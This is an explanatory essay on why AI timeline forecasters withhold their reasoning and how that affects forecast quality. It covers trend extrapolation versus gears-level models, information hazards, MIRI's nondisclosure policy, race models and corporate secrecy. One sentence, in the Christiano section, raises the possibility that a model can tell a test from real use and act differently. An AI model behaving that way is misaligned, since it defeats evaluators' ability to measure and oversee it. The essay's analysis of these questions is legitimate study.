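# Why AI timeline forecasters withhold their reasoning, and what it does to the quality of forecasts

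## What does it mean to withhold the reasoning behind an AI timeline?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers, company heads and philosophers publish timelines, which other people use to choose careers and judge how urgent safety work is. Some forecasters explain how they arrived at their date, while others give a year or a probability and decline to say much more.

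A full timeline is a probability distribution that assigns some chance to every future year. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. The median, the date with half the probability on either side, is 2030. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Reporting this forecast as "four years" would give the median accurately but leave out how widely the probability is spread.

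Ord's median is 2038, eight years later than Kokotajlo's, but they may not disagree by that much because they are forecasting different events. Kokotajlo is forecasting AI that matches top experts, while Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's event could easily come later. Some of the gap is disagreement and some comes from the different definitions, and nobody can work out the split from the two medians.

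Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines*, a discussion that began in late 2024 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI forecasters write, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 23 years away when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 92 years away when it was about machines doing every occupation.

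A forecast also needs to state its deadline. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted a passage from the book *Superforecasting* about an open letter in which economists warned Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, of inflation but gave no date. Forecasters who do this usually have a rough period in mind and assume that their readers share it. Years later, memories have faded, and the two sides argue over what the forecast meant.

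### Two ways to reach a date

Take a question with a fairly clear milestone: when will an AI system complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person a month? (Forecasters call the length of task that a model completes half the time its time horizon. The 80% version is stricter.)

One way to forecast when AGI will arrive is to extend a trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), an essay from an AI safety organisation, assumed that task length doubles every 170 days and arrived at four years. That is about 8.6 doublings, a factor of nearly 400, which is enough to go from a 25-minute task to one that takes a working month. This approach is called the outside view, which means forecasting from base rates and past trends without a detailed account of their causes. The calculation doesn't explain why the doubling time is 170 days. If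 it were 110 days, the same doublings would take about 2.6 years, and the trend alone gives no reason to expect one figure over the other.

The other way is to build a gears-level model, an account of AI progress that names the parts and causes behind the result so that a reader can check or change each one. In a toy version with invented numbers, half of the current pace comes from larger training runs and half from better methods. If training runs stop growing after the third year, the pace halves, the last year's worth of progress takes two years, and the forecast becomes five years instead of four. If training runs keep growing and, after the second year, AI systems do enough of the research to double the contribution from better methods, the pace rises by half and the forecast drops to three years and four months.

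The phrase "gears-level" goes back to a post of 12 May 2017 by a writer called Valentine. LessWrong's *Gears-Level* gives the example it started from, a box of interlocked gears. If you can see that neighbouring gears turn in alternate directions, you can work out which way a hidden gear turns, and you can't coherently imagine one gear reversing while the rest carry on. Valentine offered three tests of a model: how much else you would learn if it turned out to be false, how incoherent it is to imagine one variable being different while the model stays accurate, and whether you could work out a forgotten variable from the others. The toy model does passably, because if you forgot the share that comes from better methods, you could recover it from the total pace and the share that comes from training runs. The bare trend does badly, because its figure of 170 days isn't connected to any other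 variable.

Valentine also warned that a gears-level model is not necessarily a good one. A detailed causal story with one wrong part can easily predict less accurately than a simple extension of the trend. Most forecasters combine the two methods. Redwood Research's essay extends the trend, then gives two gears-level reasons to doubt it: growth in computing power will probably start to slow near the end of the four years, and AI systems that can handle month-long tasks might speed up AI research.

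### Four layers that a forecaster can show or keep back

"Withholding the reasoning" can mean several quite different things, depending on how much the forecaster has shown. It helps to separate four layers.

| Layer | For the month-long-task question | What a reader can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number | Four years | Plan around it and, eventually, score it |
| The type of reasoning | "I extended a trend" or "I modelled the causes" | Guess what sort of surprise would break the forecast |
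| The argument | The starting point, the doubling time, each cause and its assumed strength | Find a mistake, or swap in a different assumption |
| The private data | Unpublished test results, training budgets, notes of conversations | Check whether the inputs to the argument are true |

A forecaster can disclose the type of reasoning behind a timeline in one line without revealing the argument, yet forecasters often leave it out. Muehlhauser (2017), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists about eighteen kinds of support that a claim might have. They include careful study of papers the writer feels qualified to assess, a shallow skim of papers the writer can barely assess, expert opinion that the writer can't evaluate, a complex argument that seems strong, and a vague impression left by reading and talking to people. In one of Muehlhauser's examples, a writer whose view rested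 on many undocumented conversations laid out the general structure of the argument and marked the parts that depended on information the writer couldn't fully share.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a forecast and much of the argument behind it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, but withheld a central part. He expected systems to learn as well as people do in five to twenty years, according to The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*. He argued that today's models generalise far worse than people, who learn mathematics and programming well even though evolution can hardly have prepared them for either. Human learning therefore probably rests on some fundamental principle that machines lack, and the human case is evidence that engineers can build it. When Patel asked how, Sutskever claimed to have many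 opinions but said that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and that this was one he couldn't discuss freely. The essay *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* complains that he withheld the essential point. That's right as far as the forecast goes, because how long the work will take depends on what the missing principle is, and a listener can't examine it.

Private data matter even when the argument is public, because outsiders have to guess at inputs that insiders know. Redwood Research's essay argues that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model (pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, on huge amounts of text), and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI sees weak returns from more pretraining. Anyone can follow that inference, but OpenAI staff didn't need it because they knew what the company had trained.

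### Silence that nobody chose

The LessWrong discussion opened with a complaint that people who expect AGI within about five years often justify it in one of three ways: they say "I'm not going to explain but I've thought about this a lot", they say that people at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic seem to believe it, or they say it feels intuitive given recent progress. None of these gives the reader an argument, but only the first is withholding. The appeal to company staff is deference, which means adopting another person's forecast because of who they are. Someone who defers may have no further reasoning to hide.

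One contributor to the same discussion, Helm-Burger, withheld reasoning deliberately. Helm-Burger had been arguing for several years that AGI would arrive in about 2027, but admitted to "refusing to give my full details" in public and mentioned having gone into more depth in private. Helm-Burger did publish one part of the case, an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations per second, well below the figure in a prominent earlier forecast. If that estimate is right, today's hardware is already more than good enough and the remaining problem is algorithms.

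Another contributor had a longer argument in a messy draft but lacked the time to clean it up because other work had priority. Anyone who wanted to read the draft could ask for the link.

It is harder to say whether forecasters are withholding their reasoning when they rely on intuition. After Muehlhauser estimated the probability that various animals are conscious, he said he had "limited introspective access" to where those probabilities came from. Much expert judgment is like this. A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs may have a useful sense of how fast AI is progressing but be unable to put it into words.

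A rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would let the forecaster share their reasoning. Someone who is deliberately keeping their reasons from the public could tell them to a discreet listener, while someone with an unfinished draft could complete it if given a free month. Neither would help much if the forecast rests on intuition, though a patient questioner might draw out some of the reasoning. The three cases can look identical from outside, and a forecaster who has only a hunch can let people assume there is a secret.

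Forecasters who deliberately withhold their reasoning sometimes have commercial or personal motives, and sometimes worry about an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information. An explanation of how to build AGI, for example, is mostly harmless unless it is accurate enough that it might help somebody build it sooner.

### What counts as a good forecast

Whether secrecy makes forecasts worse depends on what makes a forecast good. A good forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. They also separate likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone doesn't require. Someone who gives each of ten events a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if five of them happen, but hasn't identified which events were more likely.

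The Brier score rewards both skills. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

- if the event happens, (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- if it does not, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The person who says 50% every time scores 0.25 on every event. A second forecaster gives 80% to five of the same ten events and 20% to the other five. Four of the first five happen, and one of the other five does. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but averages 0.16, and the whole improvement comes from distinguishing the more likely events from the less likely ones.

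The Brier score for an AGI forecast comes too late to use, because AGI arrives only once and the forecast can't be scored before then. Ord makes a related point about planning, that the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the events are already upon us. The quality of a timeline forecast therefore has to include whether other people can check it and update it as news comes in, which no score measures. Suppose you know only that a forecaster said "four years", and then you read that the supply of chips will be half what everyone expected. You can't tell how to revise the estimate, whereas with the toy model you could recalculate it in a minute.

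A published argument also contains smaller forecasts that can be checked sooner. The contributor with the unfinished draft had posted a summary of it, which started with a roughly 50% chance that AI systems would saturate RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, by the end of 2025. The summary then listed the gaps between doing well on that test and speeding up real AI research fivefold, such as longer tasks, larger codebases and slower feedback. Scoring the 50% forecast is useless, since it gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. It is still valuable as a step in the argument, because a reader who sees AI systems saturate the benchmark early or late knows which later dates to move.

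### Herd's observation

If a forecast's quality depends partly on whether others can check it, it matters which models stay private. Seth Herd spent about two decades in cognitive psychology and neuroscience before turning to AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that fit with human ones. In a note written between November 2023 and May 2024, Herd suggested that people with better gears-level (mechanistic) models of AGI are less likely to talk about them, because a correct model could speed up the wrong people. Herd thought this had made debates about strategy abstract and confused.

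Herd's own views show how the confusion could arise. Herd expects that language models with better episodic memory (memory for particular experiences) and better executive function (planning and self-control) could become AGI quite soon. Such a system would think in English and could take instructions, which Herd believes would make it easier to align than most alternatives. Herd's short timeline and guarded hope about alignment both come from expecting this kind of system. Someone who expects AGI to need an entirely new method will probably predict a later date and have a different safety problem in mind. If the two share only their conclusions, they will argue about how hard it is to align "AGI" without noticing that they mean different systems.

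Herd offered this as one theory, without counting who stays silent, and it seems too strong as stated. People stay quiet because they believe their model is good, and people with bad models believe that too. Some forecasters with detailed models do publish them, as the RE-Bench argument shows. Still, Herd knew the motive first-hand, having held back full theories as a neuroscientist for fear that they would accelerate AI. The weaker claim that people withhold some of the most useful models because they think them useful is hard to doubt.

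Herd later became somewhat more open. An answer in the LessWrong discussion explained Herd's earlier reticence: "Convincing predictions are also blueprints for progress". But Herd now thought that capable teams would soon work out the same ideas themselves, and that it had become more important for people working on alignment to take short timelines seriously. Herd then described most of the model publicly, but withheld the details of how to improve a language model's episodic memory and offered to share them by private message.

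## Could publishing a model of AI progress speed AI up?

Herd's remark that convincing predictions are also blueprints implies that publishing an account of how AI will advance could help someone build it sooner and leave the world worse off. This would require four things to be true. The account must be right, at least in the part that matters. The people building AI must not already know what it says. They must read it, believe it and change what they do. Finally, getting AI sooner must be worse than getting it later.

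The argument needs all four of these claims to be true. Each sounds reasonable alone, but if each independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be one in sixteen.

Forecasters cannot easily judge whether their own models are right. In a 2019 exchange on LessWrong, a critic of secrecy argued that predicting the future is so hard that any given model is probably wrong, and that publishing a wrong model reveals little. The critic also doubted that safety researchers understood how to reach human-level AI any better than thoughtful machine learning researchers did. Vaniver, a LessWrong administrator who also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, defended secrecy in a personal capacity. Vaniver agreed that the likelier a forecaster's thoughts are to be wrong, the less harm there is in sharing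 them. Forecasters who keep a model secret because they think it dangerous must therefore be quite confident in it, without having faced the criticism that publishing would have brought.

### Ideas, hints, money and rivals

How a published model could speed up AI progress depends on what the model contains. *What are information hazards?* describes several of the types of information hazard that the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, developers with the right background who hear that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which already public information is worth looking at. AI timelines rarely include anything as specific as a pathogen's sequence, so the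 worry is mostly about idea and attention hazards.

Vaniver argued that explaining a forecast can give away the ideas behind it. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI soon because technology X and technology Y would work well together. Explaining the forecast means saying so, and then anyone who has both can try combining them. Vaniver compared this with the period when it was unclear whether a nuclear bomb was possible. Some scientists had private information on the question, including hunches from their own experiments, and Vaniver thought it sensible of them not to discuss it openly. Vaniver also admitted that secrecy can leave a forecaster wrong. People may have already tried to combine X and Y and found that it doesn't work, but a forecaster who tells nobody about the idea won't hear this and will go on expecting AGI soon. Discussing the idea privately gives others some chance to point out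 such mistakes.

The nuclear comparison suits a forecast that depends on one surprising combination, but not a forecast that extends a trend. Someone who reads that task length doubles every 170 days doesn't learn how to bring about the next doubling.

A forecaster can leave out the specifics and still reveal where to look. Vaniver's example was the US Space Shuttle. The official justification was that it would save money, which it obviously wouldn't. Soviet planners assumed the Americans were being rational, inferred that the shuttle must have some secret use, and built a copy to be ready when the secret came out. Vaniver argued that if there had been such a use, the Soviets might well have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't.

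In Vaniver's telling, the American shuttle had no secret use, so the Soviets paid for a shuttle they didn't need. The story is decent evidence that a rival will spend heavily on a weak hint and that the hint can be wrong. But the Soviets inferred a secret use from what the Americans were building, and a forecaster who keeps quiet can't hide what AI companies are visibly building.

People with long timelines face the same problem. A contributor to the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research, suspected that AGI was further away than many people thought but didn't know how to argue it in public. The natural argument is a list of abilities that AGI would need and nobody is making progress on, but someone else can use that list as a research agenda. One researcher replied that people in the field often already know what the bottlenecks are and are stuck because they don't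 know how to fix them, so naming them again doesn't speed up progress much.

A forecast can also speed up AI by attracting investment. In 2020 a LessWrong post called *Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that companies could already afford to train language models far bigger than GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest, and that AI might therefore jump ahead as soon as they decided to pay for it. The post was an attention hazard because it gave any executive who believed it a reason to spend, even though it contained no new technique. LessWrong's moderators considered this risk and promoted the post anyway. One of them explained that open discussion of an overhang would help people coordinate, that many machine learning researchers already held the view, and that this post focused more on safety than another post making the same argument probably would. The post had also already spread on Hacker News,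 a forum popular with programmers, and promoting it would mostly reach readers who cared about safety.

Most of those reasons rest on the claim that one more post makes little difference. Advocates of stricter secrecy answer that even when most of the relevant people have heard of an idea, repeating it can still draw more attention to it, because few of them give it as much as it deserves. That's true, but it would count against nearly any writing about AI. Investment is a harder problem for the forecaster than technical ideas are, because a persuasive model can raise money even if it's wrong. The objection that publishing a wrong model does little harm therefore works for X and Y but not for investment.

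### What rivals learn about each other

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied another danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Work on safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's AI is unsafe, everyone loses everything.

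The simplest version has two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, each of which thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. At that level, the benefit of a little more caution is cancelled by the lower chance of winning.

If both capabilities are public, a team that leads by 0.2 can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is 0.2 or lower. If it were any more careful, the other team could overtake it by dropping nearly all precautions. The chance of disaster is 80%. A team that leads by 0.7 can raise its safety level to 0.7, which brings the chance down to 30%. So the information makes lopsided races safer and close races more dangerous. Close races are more common. The average lead between two random capabilities is one third, so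 the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more teams and more enmity can raise the danger and that, surprisingly, more information also raises it.

The headline result may be a weaker argument against publishing timelines than it seems. In the two-team version above, the average danger is 67% when each team knows only its own capability. It stays at 67% when each team also learns its rival's capability, though some races become safer and others more dangerous. Real AI companies know roughly how good their own systems are, so a public model that ranked the companies would add only information about rivals. Most timelines don't even do that, since they only predict when AGI will arrive. A forecast that AGI is two years away and the leading companies are level would be more likely to do harm than one that gave only the date.

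### MIRI's closed doors

MIRI made this kind of caution an institutional policy, called "nondisclosed-by-default". In 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

The policy covered research, not timelines, but it depended on the same question of what an insight might lead to. MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a goal. Soares thought the results might turn out like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the error never exceeds what the user assumed. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and work of that kind should go to as many AI researchers as possible. But the results might also turn out like probability theory,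 which can't sort cat pictures by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares saw no good way to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI had, and concluded that it should delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

Much of the rest of Soares's case would hold even if publishing didn't speed AI up. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing papers takes time. Its half-formed ideas weren't yet much use to outsiders. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. Researchers who worried about where an idea might lead were also shying away from having it, and the policy let them put off that worry until they were deciding whether to publish. When MIRI held retreats at which everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, the researchers reported thinking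 more freely. This is only their own impression, but they were well placed to notice.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, get less outside criticism, give donors less information, and have to work to maintain secrecy. It would also lose the chance to speed up other people's safety work, though this worried Soares less. The longer it withheld a result, the more likely someone else would waste effort finding it independently.

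Some evidence suggests that MIRI had been worrying too much. Before releasing logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, it checked extensively that the theory wasn't dangerous. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, called the checking paranoid, given that the work involved a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Soares noted in the same post that machine learning researchers weren't using the theory.

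Soares also argued that if deep learning was already close to AGI, hiding MIRI's new concepts would matter less, because they would have little time to influence anyone's capabilities research. MIRI adopted its secrecy policy partly because its staff disagreed about timelines and Soares didn't want a plan that was safe only if AGI was near. Forecasters who expect AGI in three years would need to justify secrecy by claiming that their model contains something that would help builders within those three years, which is a much stronger claim than that a deep insight might eventually help.

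MIRI said in 2020 that the research directions behind the policy had largely failed. The most important test of the policy would have been a secret result that worked, and MIRI never had one. In 2024 it made policy work and public communication its priorities, and in 2025 Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An organisation that wants governments to stop AI development has to explain in public why it thinks the danger is close.

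### Who has actually kept quiet?

It is hard to find clear cases of forecasters declining to explain a date on safety grounds. Herd is one, having kept the details about episodic memory private. The Alignment Forum contributor with the list of missing abilities is another, although that person was still asking whether to publish.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has described the time left before AGI as a common resource that AI researchers use up by publishing their work, which earns them status and higher salaries. He said this in September 2021 while answering questions from a group of mostly anonymous guests, and MIRI later published a partly redacted transcript as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. In his view, a quiet internal result uses up the least time, followed by a public demonstration, a paper explaining how it works, the code, and finally the trained model. He wanted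 companies such as DeepMind to let researchers keep discoveries secret, even from most of their colleagues, without losing promotions over it.

Yudkowsky was talking about research results, and a timeline model would rank very low on his scale. It usually reveals less than a demonstration, which proves that something works. The transcript's preface even includes a fairly full defence of a timeline. In it, Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. He argued that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. AI could already do many of the tasks that people had named as barriers, such as Go and basic image recognition, and the barriers they could still name were vague. The history of inventions such as the aeroplane suggested to him that the world looks much like this when a technology is close. A prominent forecast based on computing power seemed too conservative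 to him. He had also found that he was surprised equally often in both directions only when he expected rapid progress.

None of the reasons Soares gave would help anyone build AGI. He did say that insight and innovation might play a large part, without saying which insights, so he may have left out some of his reasoning. But he gave readers enough to argue with, and people who say they can't safely explain a short timeline should be able to share at least that much.

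### Would someone else have thought of it anyway?

The best objections are to the premise that AI builders don't already have the model. People working on AI capabilities outnumber those working on alignment by more than ten to one, and some of the capabilities people are extremely able. One commenter on Herd's note said it was unlikely that an alignment researcher would find a key idea that all of them had missed and would keep missing for long, and that it was rather arrogant to suppose so.

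The commenter gave the example of Conjecture, an AI safety company whose *Internal Infohazard Policy* specifically targets information that would bring AGI sooner and requires staff to mark every project as secret, private or public. According to the commenter, Conjecture kept quiet about chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It stayed secret for a month or two, during which several other people came up with the same technique and some of them published it. The commenter added that any schoolteacher would have known it was a good idea.

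Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, gives a similar history in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Several people independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. It spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well.

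One example is limited evidence, and this one is biased towards easy ideas because we hear about the secrets that other people rediscovered. If someone in 2021 had a much less obvious idea and kept it quiet, we wouldn't know about it. Still, the more important half of Christiano's account is the second, that people had the idea and mostly ignored it until it worked. Another researcher made the same point about the field in general, saying that there are far too many ideas for anyone to try them all and that the valuable thing is knowing which ones are correct. A forecaster who writes "I think X and Y fit together" without an experiment to go with it adds one more idea to a very long list.

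How many people act on the idea also depends on who is speaking. If AGI needs some new method, somebody has probably already proposed it and been ignored. People are more likely to act on the same idea if it comes from a well-known scientist who presents it in a conference keynote, controls research funding, or releases working code. This is a problem because forecasters with that kind of standing are also the ones whose reasons other people would most like to hear.

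The likelihood of rediscovery can also be a reason to stay silent. If others will publish the idea within months, a cautious person can wait for them and then discuss it freely, losing only a little time. That works quite well for a research result but less well for a timeline, because the point of explaining a short timeline is to warn people early, and by the time everyone has made the same connection, the warning is late.

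### How many days?

The probabilities below are invented to make the dispute concrete. Each is conditional on the ones above it.

| Input | Relaxed forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the model is right | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance that AI builders don't have it | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Chance that they read it and act on it | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Time saved if all of that happens | 6 months | 6 months |
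| Expected acceleration | about one day | about five weeks |

The relaxed forecaster's estimate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 6 months = 0.036 months, or about a day. The cautious forecaster's is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 6 months = 1.26 months, which is 35 times as long, although neither used outlandish numbers.

Most of the gap comes from disagreement about whether AI builders already have the model. The two forecasters differ by a factor of seven on that question, three on whether the model is right, and less than two on whether anyone would act on it. If the relaxed forecaster changed only that first input, to the cautious forecaster's 0.7, the estimate would rise from one day to about eight. If the cautious forecaster used 0.1 instead, the estimate would fall from five weeks to five or six days. Swapping this one input would make the relaxed forecaster the more worried of the two. Asking someone who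 knows what the AI companies are already working on would therefore settle more of the disagreement than arguing about whether the model is correct.

The estimates in the table all assume six months, which may be their least defensible number. Publishing an idea can't bring AI forward by more than the time others would have needed to find it. A commenter on *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* argued similarly that if you're confident you would have found a hazard yourself a week later, the person who told you can only ask you to keep it secret for a week. ("Exfohazardous" describes information that is dangerous to let out.) If a forecaster's idea is about as hard to find as chain-of-thought prompting, two months is a better guess than six, and the cautious estimate drops to about 13 days. Even that assumes the idea was the only thing holding AI back. If builders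 were also waiting for chips, having the idea two months early might save them no time.

If a hundred people each publish a model that, on its own, would be expected to speed AI up by one day, the expected total is much less than a hundred days, because the models overlap and an idea is new only the first time someone publishes it.

### Is a lost day a bad thing?

All of this assumes that earlier AI is worse. Christiano accepts that acceleration is usually harmful but thinks people overrate the harm, for two reasons that combine arithmetically.

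Progress now uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later. Christiano was writing about language model agents, systems that carry out long tasks by calling a language model many times. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on bigger models and far less on agents, so he expected a rush of easy improvements once they spent more on agents. If people made some of those improvements early, the later rush would be smaller. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable.

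Christiano also thought that a day later on was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because once AI systems are powerful, researchers can study the dangerous behaviour directly, many more people work on the problem, and governments take notice. By that estimate, losing a day in 2023 and getting back half a day later would balance out. Getting back 0.9 of a day would be clearly good, but with nothing back, the day would be lost. He therefore called himself ambivalent about speeding up agents and strongly discouraged anyone from doing it on purpose.

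Some people believe the opposite, that faster progress now attracts money and talent, which speeds up later progress. Christiano acknowledged that view and said the question wasn't straightforward, though he thought the previous ten years of AI supported his own view.

Christiano weighed this modest harm against the benefits of better public understanding. AI companies that underestimate their own systems will take too few precautions, for example because they might wrongly believe that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. The people pushing AI forward hardest already know roughly what the models can do, so published test results mostly inform everyone else. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. He didn't base the figure on a calculation,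 but it's useful to know that someone who takes AI takeover seriously thinks the benefits of openness outweigh the harm by so much.

His argument is specifically about the tasks used to test AI agents, the results, the agents' strengths and weaknesses, and small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. He wrote it to urge ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, to publish more. When the group described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude soon afterwards, it still left out the transcripts and the details of how it had built the agents.

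Much of a typical timeline model is close to what Christiano had in mind. Benchmark trends, the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and guesses about how far agents will improve all help outsiders more than AI companies. The idea that X and Y fit together is different, because Christiano's half a day depends on agents having had unusually little investment. He noted that the average offset across all kinds of progress must be zero, since speeding everything up by a day brings AGI exactly a day closer. A forecaster with a new idea that would speed up the whole field can't count on any of that speedup being offset later.

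## Which commercial and personal incentives keep reasons private?

AI companies employ many of the people best placed to forecast AI progress. These forecasters may never have to decide whether their reasons are too dangerous to publish, because the reasons belong to their employers. A trade secret is information that its owner takes steps to protect and that is valuable because rivals don't have it. An AI company's unpublished training methods and test results fit this definition, and they are also some of the best evidence of how fast AI will improve.

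Suppose an engineer thinks AI will handle month-long tasks in four years, because the length of tasks it can handle doubles every 170 days. Then a new training method at work cuts the doubling time to 85 days in internal tests, and the engineer's forecast drops to two years. The engineer can't mention the method, and rivals might infer from even a sudden change of date that the company has found something. If the engineer publishes the new date anyway, they have to defend it with public evidence, such as benchmark scores. That argument is weaker than the real one, and a critic who refuted it wouldn't change the engineer's mind.

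### Successful forecasts with missing inputs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successful forecast but leaves out what others would need to extend it. Shortly after training began, OpenAI made a very accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Staff had trained much smaller models in the same way, using at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the results. C is the computing power, c is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used, and a and b set how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. OpenAI also registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems. Most of these were accurate too, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

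The graphs measure computing power in units of one GPT-4. A reader can extend the curve to a model with ten times as much, but can't work out what the training run would cost or when a company could afford it, and would need to know both to turn the curve into a timeline.

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute (the computing power used in training), dataset construction or training method. It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say whether either would have been enough on its own. It planned to give further details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

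Outsiders have not learned much more since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29. Training data and training compute were among the least disclosed topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported, which is a problem for anyone who forecasts from benchmark trends.

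Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the index changed its questions for the first time in 2025 and also added new companies. The drops of five points for Anthropic and six for Google could easily reflect the different questions. But some companies clearly did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies on the list, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

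IBM scored 95 on the index, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM isn't racing to build the most capable model and probably has less to lose from disclosure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Developers also withhold information about models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

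### What employees may say, and what they may say after leaving

An employee who wants to publish usually needs permission. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former staff, is about safety research, but a timeline model would probably face similar reviewers. A former OpenAI policy researcher said approval had become increasingly hard to get, especially for a paper that raised a problem without offering a solution, as a short timeline often does. The *Financial Times* reported that "strategic" papers on generative AI at Google DeepMind faced a six-month embargo, and that authors had to convince several colleagues before publishing.

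Experiences vary even within one company. Leo Gao said OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk and that he hadn't felt pressure to stop, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who had left the company, recalled pushback on several projects.

Leaving an AI company doesn't necessarily free an employee to talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI timeline forecast has a median of 2030, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back such shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then released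 most former employees from the promise.

The promise covered only criticism, but criticism and forecasts are hard to separate. A former employee who says that AGI is near and that the company isn't ready for it is making both. OpenAI's change of policy made it safer to say this in public, but didn't allow anyone to publish the confidential results that might have supported it.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues for legally protecting employees who blow the whistle on lawbreaking or extreme risks. That would help an employee who knew the company had hidden a dangerous test result. It would do less for one who privately expected AGI in two years because of a promising training method, since the company wouldn't have broken any law.

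### An investor's reasons to talk

A forecast can be worth money to the person who makes it. In June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted human-level AI in 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. He then founded a hedge fund with the same name. *基金神童折戟对人工智能泡沫意味着什么？* (Cassidy, 2026), a New Yorker column in Chinese translation, describes how Aschenbrenner built the fund on the essay's enthusiastic reception in Silicon Valley.

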